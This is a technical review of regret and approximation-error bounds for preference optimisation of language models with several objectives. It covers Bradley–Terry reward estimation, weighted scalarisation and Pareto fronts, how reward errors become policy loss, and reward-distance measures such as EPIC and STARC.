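# Regret and approximation-error bounds for preference optimisation with several objectives

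## Preference data, multiple objectives and the measures of loss

Preference optimisation trains language models on human judgements about which of two responses is better. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, a function that scores responses, to these judgements, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score highly. One score is often not enough, because a developer may want an assistant that is both helpful and harmless, and the more helpful of two responses may be the less safe one. The developer therefore fits a separate reward model for each quality and trains on some combination of them. Each reward model is partly wrong, because it rests on a finite number of judgements and on assumptions about how people judge. Regret and approximation-error bounds are theorems that put an upper limit on how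 far these errors can make the trained model fall short of the best model the developer could have trained with perfect knowledge of the rewards.

The theory is young, but Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, and Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, both prove guarantees under restrictive conditions, such as rewards that are linear in known features. Paunova's claim (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models*, that the field has no convergence guarantees is therefore too strong. Paunova also lists as an open problem how the amount of data needed grows with the number of objectives.

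### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

A prompt $x$ is drawn from some distribution $\rho$, and $y$ denotes a response. A policy $\pi$, such as a language model, gives each prompt a probability distribution $\pi(\cdot\mid x)$ over responses. A comparison consists of a prompt, two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a label recording which response a person preferred.

Nearly all of the theory links labels to rewards through the Bradley–Terry model, which has the form

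$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the first response has a reward 1 higher than the second, people prefer it with probability $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$. A gap of 2 gives 0.88, a gap of 3 gives 0.95, and a gap of 0 gives 0.5. The reward gap is the natural logarithm of the odds of preference, so a gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1.

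Preference labels do not determine the zero point of the reward. Rewards of 3 and 2 give the same label probabilities as rewards of 103 and 102, and one can add a different constant for every prompt without changing those probabilities. Comparisons therefore identify only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Theorists make the reward unique by fixing the constant by convention. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, require the reward parameters to sum to zero, while Xiong and Singh fix the average reward of one known policy. The choice usually makes no difference, because a constant changes every policy's value by the same amount and cancels when one policy's value is subtracted from another's. But it does matter when objectives are combined non-linearly, for example by multiplying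 their values together. Zhong and colleagues warn that different constants may then favour different policies.

### Several objectives and three kinds of data

With $m$ objectives there are $m$ reward functions, $r_1, \dots, r_m$. Training on several rewards is now common, and Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) say in *GDPO* that the usual method is to optimise their sum, often weighted. Many of the rewards in their experiments are not learned from people but are fixed rules, such as a check that the output has the required format. The bounds concern rewards that developers have to infer from comparisons, and for these rewards the kind of label matters.

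Annotators can compare responses on one objective at a time, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset of comparisons between chatbot responses has a separate subset for each. Xiong and Singh argue that people find such comparisons easier than judging which response is better overall. With $n$ comparisons for each of $m$ objectives, the total is $N = mn$.

Alternatively, annotators weigh the objectives themselves and give one overall verdict. If they use a weighted sum, the label depends only on the weighted sum of the reward gaps. With equal weights, a response that is 2 better on helpfulness and 1 worse on harmlessness wins with probability 0.62, and so does a response that ties on helpfulness and is 1 better on harmlessness. Developers cannot distinguish these two cases from overall labels, however many they collect. They therefore learn the combined reward but not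 the reward for each objective, and cannot change the weights afterwards.

In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) sort earlier work into these two categories and add an intermediate case, in which the annotator compares options under a weighting stated by the learner. In their own approach, the annotator can declare two options incomparable when each is better on some objective. This shows where the objectives conflict, which a forced overall choice would hide.

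Comparisons can also come from different groups of people, with a record of which group supplied each one. Zhong and colleagues call the groups "parties" and give each its own reward function and its own $n$ comparisons.

Formally, a group's reward and an objective's reward play the same part. Each has an index $i$, a set of comparisons carrying that index, and a Bradley–Terry model with its own reward $r_i$, and a single policy has one value for each $i$. The estimation is the same whether the index stands for "harmlessness" or "patients". Xiong and Singh accordingly treat earlier work on groups as a special case of work on objectives. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, also treat the two alike, using a single variable for "hidden context" that can stand for the objective an annotator had in mind or for the annotator's identity. The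 weights differ in meaning, since a weight on harmlessness is a design choice about a product, while a weight on a group is a judgement about how much those people count.

The equivalence also means that losing the index does the same damage in both settings. Zhong and colleagues give an example with three alternatives, A, B and C. Half of the population assigns them rewards of 1, ½ and 0, and the other half assigns 0, ½ and 1. When the labels are pooled, every pair splits exactly 50–50, so a single fitted reward scores all three equally and cannot identify B as the compromise that gives everyone ½. The plain average of the two rewards is also the same for all three, so the loss appears only under a rule that gives extra weight to whoever is worse off.

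When annotators differ in how strongly they prefer a response, a pooled fit can favour the response with the lower average value. Suppose 80% of annotators value the first of two responses 1 unit above the second, and 20% value it 5 units below. The average gap is −0.2, which favours the second response. But the pooled probability of preferring the first is $0.8 \times 0.731 + 0.2 \times 0.007 \approx 0.59$, which a Bradley–Terry fit turns into a gap of about +0.35 in favour of the first. This happens because the logistic curve flattens out, so a very strong preference counts for little more than a strong one. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and pairs chosen uniformly at random, such a fit ranks each response by its Borda count, the average probability that it beats the alternatives. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that any training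 objective of this type amounts to a voting rule, whether or not the developer meant to choose one.

### Weighted sums, the Pareto front and the KL penalty

The value of a policy on objective $i$ is its expected reward,

$$V_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_i(x,y)\big].$$

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of Pareto optimal policies. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with five options, whose values on two objectives are (0.1, 0.1), (0.8, 0.2), (0.3, 0.5), (0.8, 0.7) and (0.1, 0.2). Only (0.8, 0.7) is Pareto optimal. The option (0.8, 0.2) is weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that no other option is strictly better on both objectives.

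The front usually contains many policies, and a developer has to end up with one. Scalarisation settles the matter by turning the rewards into a single number. The weighted sum is by far the most popular method for multi-objective decision processes, according to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026). It takes weights $w_i \ge 0$ that add up to 1 and sets

$$r_w(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^m w_i\, r_i(x,y), \qquad J_w(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^m w_i\, V_i(\pi).$$

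Other rules, such as maximising the worst-off objective, are non-linear and need separate treatment.

Qiu and colleagues prove that a developer can reach every Pareto optimal policy by varying the weights if policies may randomise and all weights are positive. They also prove that this can fail if policies must be deterministic. For example, three responses might have values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). All three are Pareto optimal among deterministic policies, but a weighted sum never picks the third, because it always scores 0.4 while one of the first two scores at least 0.5. If policies may randomise, an even mixture of the first two is worth (0.5, 0.5) and dominates the third, which is then no longer Pareto optimal. Language models do randomise, so the first result applies to them in principle.

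Weighting the objectives does not always let a developer select a particular mixture of responses. If two responses have values (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2) on two objectives, every mixture of them is Pareto optimal. Unequal weights make the weighted sum highest at one of the two responses, and equal weights leave all mixtures tied, so no weights single out a 70–30 mixture.

In practice developers also keep the trained policy close to a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before preference training. Zhu and colleagues recall one reason: as a policy climbs a learned reward, its true reward at first rises and then falls. The standard remedy is a charge for distance from the reference, in the form that Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, and many others use:

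$$J_{w,\beta}(\pi) = J_w(\pi) - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as they move apart. The coefficient $\beta > 0$ is the weight on this penalty, and some papers write it as $1/\eta$. The maximiser has a closed form, $\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\big(r_w(x,y)/\beta\big)$, so it is unique and randomises unless the reference policy is deterministic.

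In the example with two responses, suppose the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, $\beta = 0.1$ and the weights are 0.4 and 0.6. The scalarised rewards are then 0.56 and 0.44, and the policy gives the first response a probability of 0.77. Small changes in the weights now produce small changes in the policy. But the policy also gives some probability to every response that the reference policy can produce, including dominated ones, so it may lie off the Pareto front of the unpenalised values.

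### Suboptimality and regret

Suboptimality is the loss from using the learned policy $\hat\pi$ in place of the best policy $\pi^*$, with the true rewards as the measure of both:

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi) = J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi).$$

$J$ may stand for $J_w$ or for $J_{w,\beta}$. The best policy and the size of the gap both depend on which is meant, so readers need to check which one a theorem uses. The measure also depends on the weights. If two responses have values (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, a policy that always gives the second response is Pareto optimal but has a suboptimality of 0.8. Qiu and colleagues study a measure without fixed weights, the Pareto suboptimality gap, which is roughly the smallest amount that must be added to all of a policy's values before no other policy dominates it. This gap is zero for exactly the weakly Pareto optimal policies, including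 the one just described, so a developer with particular weights in mind learns little from it.

Regret belongs to online learning, where the learner deploys a policy, collects new comparisons, updates the policy and repeats this for $T$ rounds. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, define it as the sum of the suboptimalities along the way:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi_t).$$

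If the suboptimality in round $t$ is $1/\sqrt{t}$, then after 10,000 rounds the last policy is 0.01 short of the best and the regret is about 199. If it is $1/t$, the regret is just under 10. Dividing regret by $T$ gives the average suboptimality, which is also the expected suboptimality of a policy picked at random from the $T$ policies, so an algorithm with low regret also yields a good policy. A good final policy does not guarantee low regret, however. A learner that gathers data for 5,000 rounds with a policy 0.5 short of the best, then plays an optimal policy in every later round, has a regret of 2,500. Some papers use "regret" for the suboptimality of one policy learned from a fixed dataset, and their results are not comparable with bounds on the sum over rounds.

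### Where the errors come from

Let $\hat r_i$ be the reward that a developer fits to $n$ comparisons, and $\bar r_i$ the reward that the same procedure would settle on with unlimited data. Apart from the arbitrary constant,

$$\hat r_i - r_i = \underbrace{(\hat r_i - \bar r_i)}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{(\bar r_i - r_i)}_{\text{approximation error}}.$$

Estimation error shrinks as comparisons accumulate. For a single pair of responses with a true gap of 1, the fitted gap after $n$ comparisons has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n \times 0.73 \times 0.27}$, which is 0.23 with 100 comparisons and 0.023 with 10,000. How fast the error shrinks for responses the trained policy would produce depends on coverage, meaning how informative the comparisons are about those responses.

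Collecting more labels does not remove approximation error. In the example of the 80% and the 20%, the pooled fit converges to +0.35, although the true average is −0.2. A reward model that lacks a relevant feature has the same problem. Zhu and colleagues rule this error out by assuming that the true reward is linear in $d$ known features, which for a language model would come from the network with its last layer removed. They acknowledge that training could also change these features in InstructGPT, the early OpenAI model they use as an example.

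Optimisation error arises when training does not find the policy that maximises the learned objective. Most of the bounds assume it is zero. Zhu and colleagues analyse the exact maximiser of a reward, and Wu and colleagues analyse the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that convergence arguments for multi-objective RLHF rely on exact best responses, whereas production systems optimise a non-convex neural policy with approximate values.

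Experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that the gap is real. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, samples several responses to a prompt and rescales their total rewards within that group. In a group of two, totals of 0 and 1 become −0.71 and +0.71, and so do totals of 0 and 2, so the algorithm treats a response that satisfied two objectives the same as one that satisfied only one. Rescaling each reward separately before adding them raised one small model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, by up to 6.3%. Both runs used the same reward functions, so errors in the rewards cannot explain the difference. However, separate rescaling also changes the effective weights, so the comparison does not test optimisation alone.

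Fitting the rewards can have the same problem. Drago and colleagues show that with two or more objectives and an "incomparable" label, the likelihood loss is non-convex for every model that behaves sensibly for extreme reward gaps. Their bound therefore contains a term that does not vanish as the amount of data grows.

With zero optimisation error, there are five stages from data to loss: comparisons, reward estimates, scalarised reward, policy, and loss in true value. For example, suppose response A beats response B by 1 on helpfulness but loses to it by 0.8 on harmlessness. With equal weights, A is better by 0.1. Out of 100 comparisons on each objective, annotators should prefer A about 73 times for helpfulness and B about 69 times for harmlessness. Suppose they instead prefer A 70 times for helpfulness and B 72 times for harmlessness. The estimated gaps are then +0.85 and −0.94, and the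 scalarised gap is −0.05. A policy that maximises the scalarised reward without a KL penalty therefore always answers with B, at a loss of 0.1 in true value. Such a reversal would happen in roughly a quarter of datasets of this size, and almost never with 10,000 comparisons per objective.

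## How an error in the reward becomes a loss for the policy

Suppose that a developer has fitted $m$ reward models, chosen weights, and found the policy $\hat\pi$ that scores highest on the weighted sum, without a KL penalty. Let $\hat J_w(\pi)$ be the value of a policy under the learned rewards and $J_w(\pi)$ its value under the true ones. The developer can compute only $\hat J_w$, but the suboptimality is a difference in $J_w$. Adding and subtracting the learned value of each policy connects the two:

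$$J_w(\pi^*) - J_w(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{\big[J_w(\pi^*) - \hat J_w(\pi^*)\big]}_{\text{error on the best policy}} + \underbrace{\big[\hat J_w(\pi^*) - \hat J_w(\hat\pi)\big]}_{\text{gap under the learned reward}} + \underbrace{\big[\hat J_w(\hat\pi) - J_w(\hat\pi)\big]}_{\text{error on the learned policy}}.$$

The gap under the learned reward is at most zero, because $\hat\pi$ has the highest learned value of all policies. A loss can therefore arise only if the learned reward underrates the best policy or overrates the learned one. If the learned weighted sum is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth for every prompt and response, each of these errors is at most $\varepsilon$, and

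$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi) \le 2\varepsilon.$$

If training stops 0.05 short of the highest learned value, the bound rises by 0.05.

The factor of 2 cannot be improved. Suppose two responses have true rewards 0.2 apart, and the learned reward underrates the better one and overrates the worse one by $\varepsilon = 0.1$ each. Their learned rewards are then equal, so the learner may pick the worse response and lose 0.2, which is $2\varepsilon$. If the true rewards were more than 0.2 apart, errors of this size could not reverse the order.

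The error in a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the errors. If reward $i$ is within $\varepsilon_i$ of the truth everywhere, then

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi) \le 2\sum_{i=1}^m w_i\,\varepsilon_i.$$

With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and errors of 0.05 and 0.3, the bound is 0.15. The error on the second objective is six times as large as the error on the first, but it contributes 0.06 to the bound while the first contributes 0.09.

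Comparisons determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt, and this constant cancels between the two error terms. We can therefore choose the constants that minimise $\varepsilon$, and $2\varepsilon$ is then the difference between the largest and smallest errors at a prompt.

Reward errors accumulate over a sequence of decisions. *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a bound in which the reward error contributes $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is the weight on a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. This is $200\varepsilon$ when $\gamma = 0.99$, and $2\varepsilon$ again when there is a single decision ($\gamma = 0$). The bound has further terms because the learner must also estimate how the environment responds to its actions. It applies only relative to a restricted class of alternative policies.

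### An example with three responses

Let responses A, B and C have rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0 on the first objective and 0, 0.6 and 1 on the second. With equal weights, B is worth 0.6 and the other two are worth 0.5. Suppose the first reward model overrates A by 0.3 and everything else is exact. A's learned value is 0.65, so the learner picks A and loses 0.1.

The error on the best policy is 0, the gap under the learned reward is −0.05, and the error on the learned policy is 0.15, for a total of 0.1. The weighted bound is $2 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.3$. Shifting the first reward by a constant, so that its errors range from −0.15 to 0.15, reduces the bound to 0.15.

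The loss does not grow in proportion to the error. If the model overrates A by 0.19, the learner still picks B and loses nothing. At 0.21 the loss jumps to 0.1 and stays there for any larger error. With a KL penalty, the policy changes smoothly instead, and for small errors the loss in the penalised objective is quadratic in the error.

The loss also depends on the direction of the error. Underrating A by 0.3 causes no loss, because A was not the best response. Errors on different objectives can cancel each other. If the first model overrates A by 0.3 and the second underrates it by 0.3, A's learned value is correct, although the weighted bound has risen to 0.6.

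Whether the same error causes a loss depends on the weights. Let the first objective have weight $w$ and the second $1-w$. B is the best response for $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6, but the overrated A is chosen once $1.3w$ exceeds 0.6, at $w \approx 0.46$. The loss there is about 0.14, equal to the bound after the shift, $0.3w$. Above $w = 0.6$, A is the best response, so overrating it does no harm. A developer who tests a reward model under one set of weights therefore cannot assume that the result holds for another.

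### Average error and worst-case error

The $2\varepsilon$ bound assumes that the error is at most $\varepsilon$ on every response. Developers measure only the average error over responses or pairs like those in their data. Suppose the learned reward is exact except for one response that makes up 0.1% of the data, whose true reward is 0 and whose learned reward is 1. The best response has a true reward of 0.9. The average absolute error is 0.001, and the reward model ranks at least 99.8% of randomly drawn pairs correctly. The learner still picks the rare response every time and loses 0.9 in true reward.

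To turn an average error into a bound, one has to account for the change in distribution. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of responses in the data, and let $C_\pi$ be the largest value of $\pi(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x)$, the factor by which a policy $\pi$ produces a response more often than the data contain it. If the average absolute error over the data is $\bar\varepsilon$, the average error over the policy's responses is at most $C_\pi\bar\varepsilon$, and so

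$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi) \le (C_{\pi^*} + C_{\hat\pi})\,\bar\varepsilon.$$

For the policy that always gives the rare response, $C_{\hat\pi}$ is 1,000, so an average reward error of 0.001 can become an error of 1 under that policy.

If the data distribution for a single prompt gives every response a probability of at least $p$, the loss is at most $\bar\varepsilon/p$, so a small enough average error guarantees a small loss. With $p = 0.001$, for example, an average error of 0.0001 limits the loss to 0.1. But no average error above zero guarantees a small loss for every data distribution, because a distribution can make a badly overrated response arbitrarily rare. Even for a fixed distribution, the guarantee has little practical value for language models, because $p$ is at most one divided by the number of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$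 sequences of 100 tokens.

Ordinary errors can cause large losses, because choosing the highest score favours responses with positive errors. Suppose 1,000 responses are equally good, one more is better by 0.2, and the reward model makes independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average absolute error is 0.08, but the largest overestimate among the 1,000 equally good responses is typically about 0.32. The learner therefore misses the best response nearly nine times in ten, and each miss loses 0.2, more than twice the average error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) attributes this to estimating an objective from data and then optimising it, and concludes that held-out accuracy on comparisons does not guarantee a good policy.

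Zhu and colleagues prove that the problem can persist however much data the developer collects. They construct an example with four possible responses and linear rewards in which the policy that maximises the fitted reward has an expected loss of at least 0.1 for every $n > 1$. The maximum likelihood estimate still converges in this example when one measures its error on the kinds of comparison in the data. Pessimism, which chooses a policy for its guaranteed value, reduces the loss in the same example at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$.

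A simpler case shows how extra data can fail to help. Suppose annotators compare a bad response with the best one only once, and the bad response's true reward is lower by 1. They still prefer the bad response with probability 0.27. If they do, the maximum likelihood estimate gives it the highest reward the model allows, and the learner picks it. The expected loss is therefore at least 0.27, even if the developer collects a million comparisons between other responses.

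These examples assume that the learner finds and selects the highest-scoring response, however rare it is, but actual training may never do so. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that wrong rewards on responses that are improbable under the initial policy have a negligible effect on policy gradient training, which repeatedly adjusts the policy to raise its expected reward. In the usual softmax policies, a response contributes to each adjustment in proportion to its probability, so a rare response has almost no influence at first.

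This protection depends on how long training lasts. When a policy with only two responses is trained by following the gradient, the time an overrated response needs to take over is roughly inversely proportional to its initial probability, so even a rare one takes over eventually. The result also does not cover errors on responses that the initial policy already produces often. The protection therefore makes the worst case less likely in short training runs, but does not change the bound for a policy that fully maximises the learned reward.

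*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training with a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can raise the true reward much more slowly than training with one that gets most pairs wrong. This happens when the accurate model gives nearly equal scores to the responses that the initial policy produces, so the training signal is weak. The $2\varepsilon$ bound doesn't account for this because it assumes that training reaches the maximum.

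### Distances between reward functions

The largest error can also be too strict a measure. If a learned reward is 100 times the true one, every error is large, but both rewards have the same best policy. The measure can be too lenient as well, because a reward that is close to zero everywhere is close to its own negative, which ranks all policies in the opposite order. Several researchers have therefore designed distances that ignore harmless differences between rewards and still bound the loss.

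Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. They work with sequential problems, in which an agent in state $s$ takes action $a$ and moves to state $s'$. One harmless change in such problems is potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for some function $\Phi$ of the state. EPIC removes it by replacing a reward $R$ with

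$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are independent random states and actions. For a single response to a prompt, $\gamma$ is 0 and potential shaping is just a constant for each prompt, the same constant that comparisons leave undetermined. The formula then subtracts the prompt's average reward.

The EPIC distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen "coverage distribution" $\mathcal{D}$. It runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones, and multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change the distance. In the example with responses A, B and C, if all three are equally likely under $\mathcal{D}$, the correlation between the true and learned weighted sums is 0.19 and the distance is 0.64. A single error of 0.15 in the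 weighted sum produces such a large distance because the true values differ by only 0.1.

Gleave and colleagues prove that the policy that is optimal for the learned reward $\hat R$ loses at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R,\hat R)$$

under the true reward $R$. Here $K$ must be large enough that neither the truly optimal policy nor the optimal policy for $\hat R$ ever produces a transition more than $K$ times as often as $\mathcal{D}$ does. It plays the same part as $C_\pi$ above, and the developer has to choose $\mathcal{D}$ without knowing either policy. A uniform distribution always satisfies the condition when there are finitely many states and actions, but $K$ may then be as large as the number of possible transitions.

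Gleave and colleagues show what can happen when $\mathcal{D}$ misses the transitions that matter, using a simulated point that has to move around a wall to reach a goal. They designed a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward except near one distant spot, where it is higher than at the goal. They measured the distance from the true reward to Mirage and to a reward learned from preferences, using data from a random policy, an expert policy and a mixture of the two.

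| Reward used in training | Distance on random data | Distance on expert data | Distance on mixed data | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Training on the true reward gave a return of −5.2. On random or expert data, Mirage looks better than the reward learned from preferences, although training on it produces a far worse policy. The random and expert policies rarely or never visit the distant spot, and only the mixture of the two reaches it often enough to reveal Mirage's error.

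EPIC's adjustment has a related weakness, because pairing states at random produces transitions that could never occur. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward is likely to be arbitrary for such a transition. The paper's alternative, DARD, requires a model of the environment, from which it draws next states, so it evaluates rewards closer to their training data. DARD predicted policy performance better than EPIC in two simulated environments, but the paper gives no bound on the loss. For single responses scored from the prompt and response alone, the two adjustments are identical, so DARD does not solve the problem of rare responses.

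Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances with a stronger guarantee. A STARC distance removes every change that leaves the ordering of policies intact, divides each reward by its size, and then measures how far apart the results are. Let $d$ be such a distance, and take any two policies for which the learned reward rates $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$. Then

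$$J(\pi_1) - J(\pi_2) \le U\,\big(\max_\pi J(\pi) - \min_\pi J(\pi)\big)\, d(R,\hat R),$$

where the constant $U$ depends on the environment and the chosen distance but not on the rewards. The bound covers every change of policy that the learned reward favours, so it does not require training to reach the maximum. It also measures the loss against the range of values that policies can achieve. Skalse and colleagues criticise the EPIC bound because $\lVert R\rVert_2$ can be enormous when this range is tiny.

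They also prove a lower bound of the same form. If the distance is large, then for some pair of policies, following the learned reward causes a correspondingly large loss. Gleave and colleagues had argued that no reward distance can have this property in arbitrary environments, since in some environments actions make no difference and nothing can be lost. The two results are compatible because a STARC distance, unlike EPIC, accounts for the environment's transitions.

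Coverage still matters in the STARC bound, although no coverage distribution appears in it. The distance must give positive weight to errors on every transition that affects the ordering of policies, and $U$ has to be large if some of these weights are very small. The theorems also assume finitely many states and actions.

In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance. Distances are harder to estimate in continuous environments. In a simulated task with a robotic arm, sampling gave a distance of about 0.9 between two equivalent rewards, whose true distance is 0, and 1.7 between opposite rewards. Such estimates can rank reward models, but they are too high to use in a bound.

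### Distances with several objectives

A distance that ignores scale, such as EPIC, gives a guarantee for the weighted sum only if it is measured between the true and learned sums. Measuring it for each objective and adding the results with the weights can miss errors that matter. Suppose the learned reward for the first objective is exactly twice the true one and the second is exact. Both EPIC distances are zero, but in the example with A, B and C the learned weighted sums are now 1, 0.9 and 0.5, so the learner picks A and loses 0.1. Doubling a reward does not change which policy is best for that objective alone, but in a weighted sum it has the same effect as doubling the objective's weight. The bound $2\sum_i w_i\varepsilon_i$ avoids this problem because the $\varepsilon_i$ include errors of scale.

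Kim, Yoo and Woo (2024), in *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation*, do add up EPIC bounds, but for a different purpose. They start from recordings of two experts with different priorities, such as speed and energy efficiency, and infer a reward $\tilde r_i$ from each. They then look for policies that strike other compromises, by learning a new reward $\tilde r$ at chosen distances from the existing ones. Their argument writes the loss on the weighted sum as a weighted sum of losses on the two objectives. On each objective it replaces the best compromise policy with the best policy for that objective alone, which can only increase the total. Applying the EPIC bound to each objective then gives

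$$\mathrm{SubOpt} \le 32\,K\,\lVert r_w\rVert_2\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{2} w_i\, D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(\tilde r,\tilde r_i) + \frac{L}{K}\,\Delta\Big),$$

where $L$ limits how quickly the rewards can change between similar transitions, and $\Delta$ measures how far the new policy's transitions are from $\mathcal{D}$.

This bound cannot approach zero when the objectives conflict, because it includes what a compromise between them gives up on each one. In the example with A, B and C, that accounts for most of the bound. A learner with perfect rewards picks B and loses nothing, but B is 0.4 short of the best response on each objective, so the bound is already 0.4 after the replacement step. The true weighted sum is also at an EPIC distance of about 0.67 from each objective's own reward, so the sum in the formula is about 0.67 even with no error in the rewards.

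The $\tilde r_i$ in the formula are also inferred rewards, but the derivation treats them as the true ones. If each is wrong by up to $\varepsilon_i$, a complete bound has an additional term of $2\sum_i w_i\varepsilon_i/(1-\gamma)$. Kim and colleagues assume that the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ is an equal mixture of transitions from the policies that are optimal for each $\tilde r_i$. This guarantees coverage of those policies, and $\Delta$ accounts for the new policy.

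Their experiments support EPIC as a training tool but do not test the bound. They compared versions of the method on a simulated running task that traded speed against energy, using hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible values a set of policies dominates. EPIC scored 4.97, plain correlation 4.02, and mean squared error 3.37.

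## Estimating rewards from comparisons and the role of data coverage

The bounds on the loss take the errors in the learned rewards as given. These errors depend on how many comparisons the developer has and which responses the annotators compared. With $m$ objectives, the developer fits each reward model to its own comparisons, so single-objective theory applies to each fit.

### The maximum likelihood estimate

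In the linear model of Zhu and colleagues, the reward is $r(x,y) = \theta^{*\top}\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi(x,y)$ is the vector of $d$ known features and $\theta^*$ is an unknown parameter vector. Feature vectors have length at most $L$ and parameter vectors have length at most $B$, so no reward exceeds $LB$ in absolute value. For comparison $i$, let $z_i$ be the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. A parameter vector $\theta$ gives the observed label the probability $\sigma(\theta^\top z_i)$, and the maximum likelihood estimate makes all the labels together as probable as possible:

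$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_{\theta}\; \sum_{i=1}^n \log \sigma(\theta^\top z_i).$$

The error bound depends on the data through the covariance matrix of the feature differences,

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n z_i z_i^\top.$$

For a parameter error $\Delta = \hat\theta - \theta^*$, the norm $\lVert\Delta\rVert_\Sigma = \sqrt{\Delta^\top\Sigma\Delta}$ is the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward gap over the pairs that the annotators compared. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

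$$\lVert\hat\theta-\theta^*\rVert_{\Sigma+\lambda I} \;\le\; \varepsilon_n := C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2}.$$

Here $C$ is a universal constant, and $\lambda$ is a small positive number that makes the matrix invertible. If the feature differences in the data span every direction, $\lambda$ can be zero, and the error is of order $\sqrt{d/n}/\gamma$.

The proof compares the curvature of the likelihood with the noise in the labels. The average negative log-likelihood over the comparisons has curvature at least $\gamma\Sigma$. Its gradient at $\theta^*$ would be zero with unlimited data, but with $n$ random labels it is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ in the inverse-covariance norm. The estimate fits the labels at least as well as $\theta^*$ does. Up to constants, this is possible only if $\gamma\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 \le \sqrt{d/n}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$, and dividing by $\gamma\lVert\Delta\rVert$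 gives the bound.

The number $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over all the reward gaps that the model permits:

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{2+e^{2LB}+e^{-2LB}}.$$

The lemma as printed has $LB$ in the exponents, but its proof requires $2LB$, because a gap is the difference between two rewards. The exponential arises because the logistic curve flattens as the gap grows. A gap of 5 gives a preference probability of 0.993 and a gap of 6 gives 0.998, so a developer can distinguish them only by counting how often annotators prefer the lower-reward response, which happens fewer than seven times per thousand comparisons in either case. The slope at a gap of $z$ is roughly $e^{-|z|}$, so $1/\gamma$ grows like $e^{2LB}$, and the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows like $e^{4LB}$. The bound uses the slope at the largest permitted gap even if annotators never compare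 responses that far apart, so it can be far too loose.

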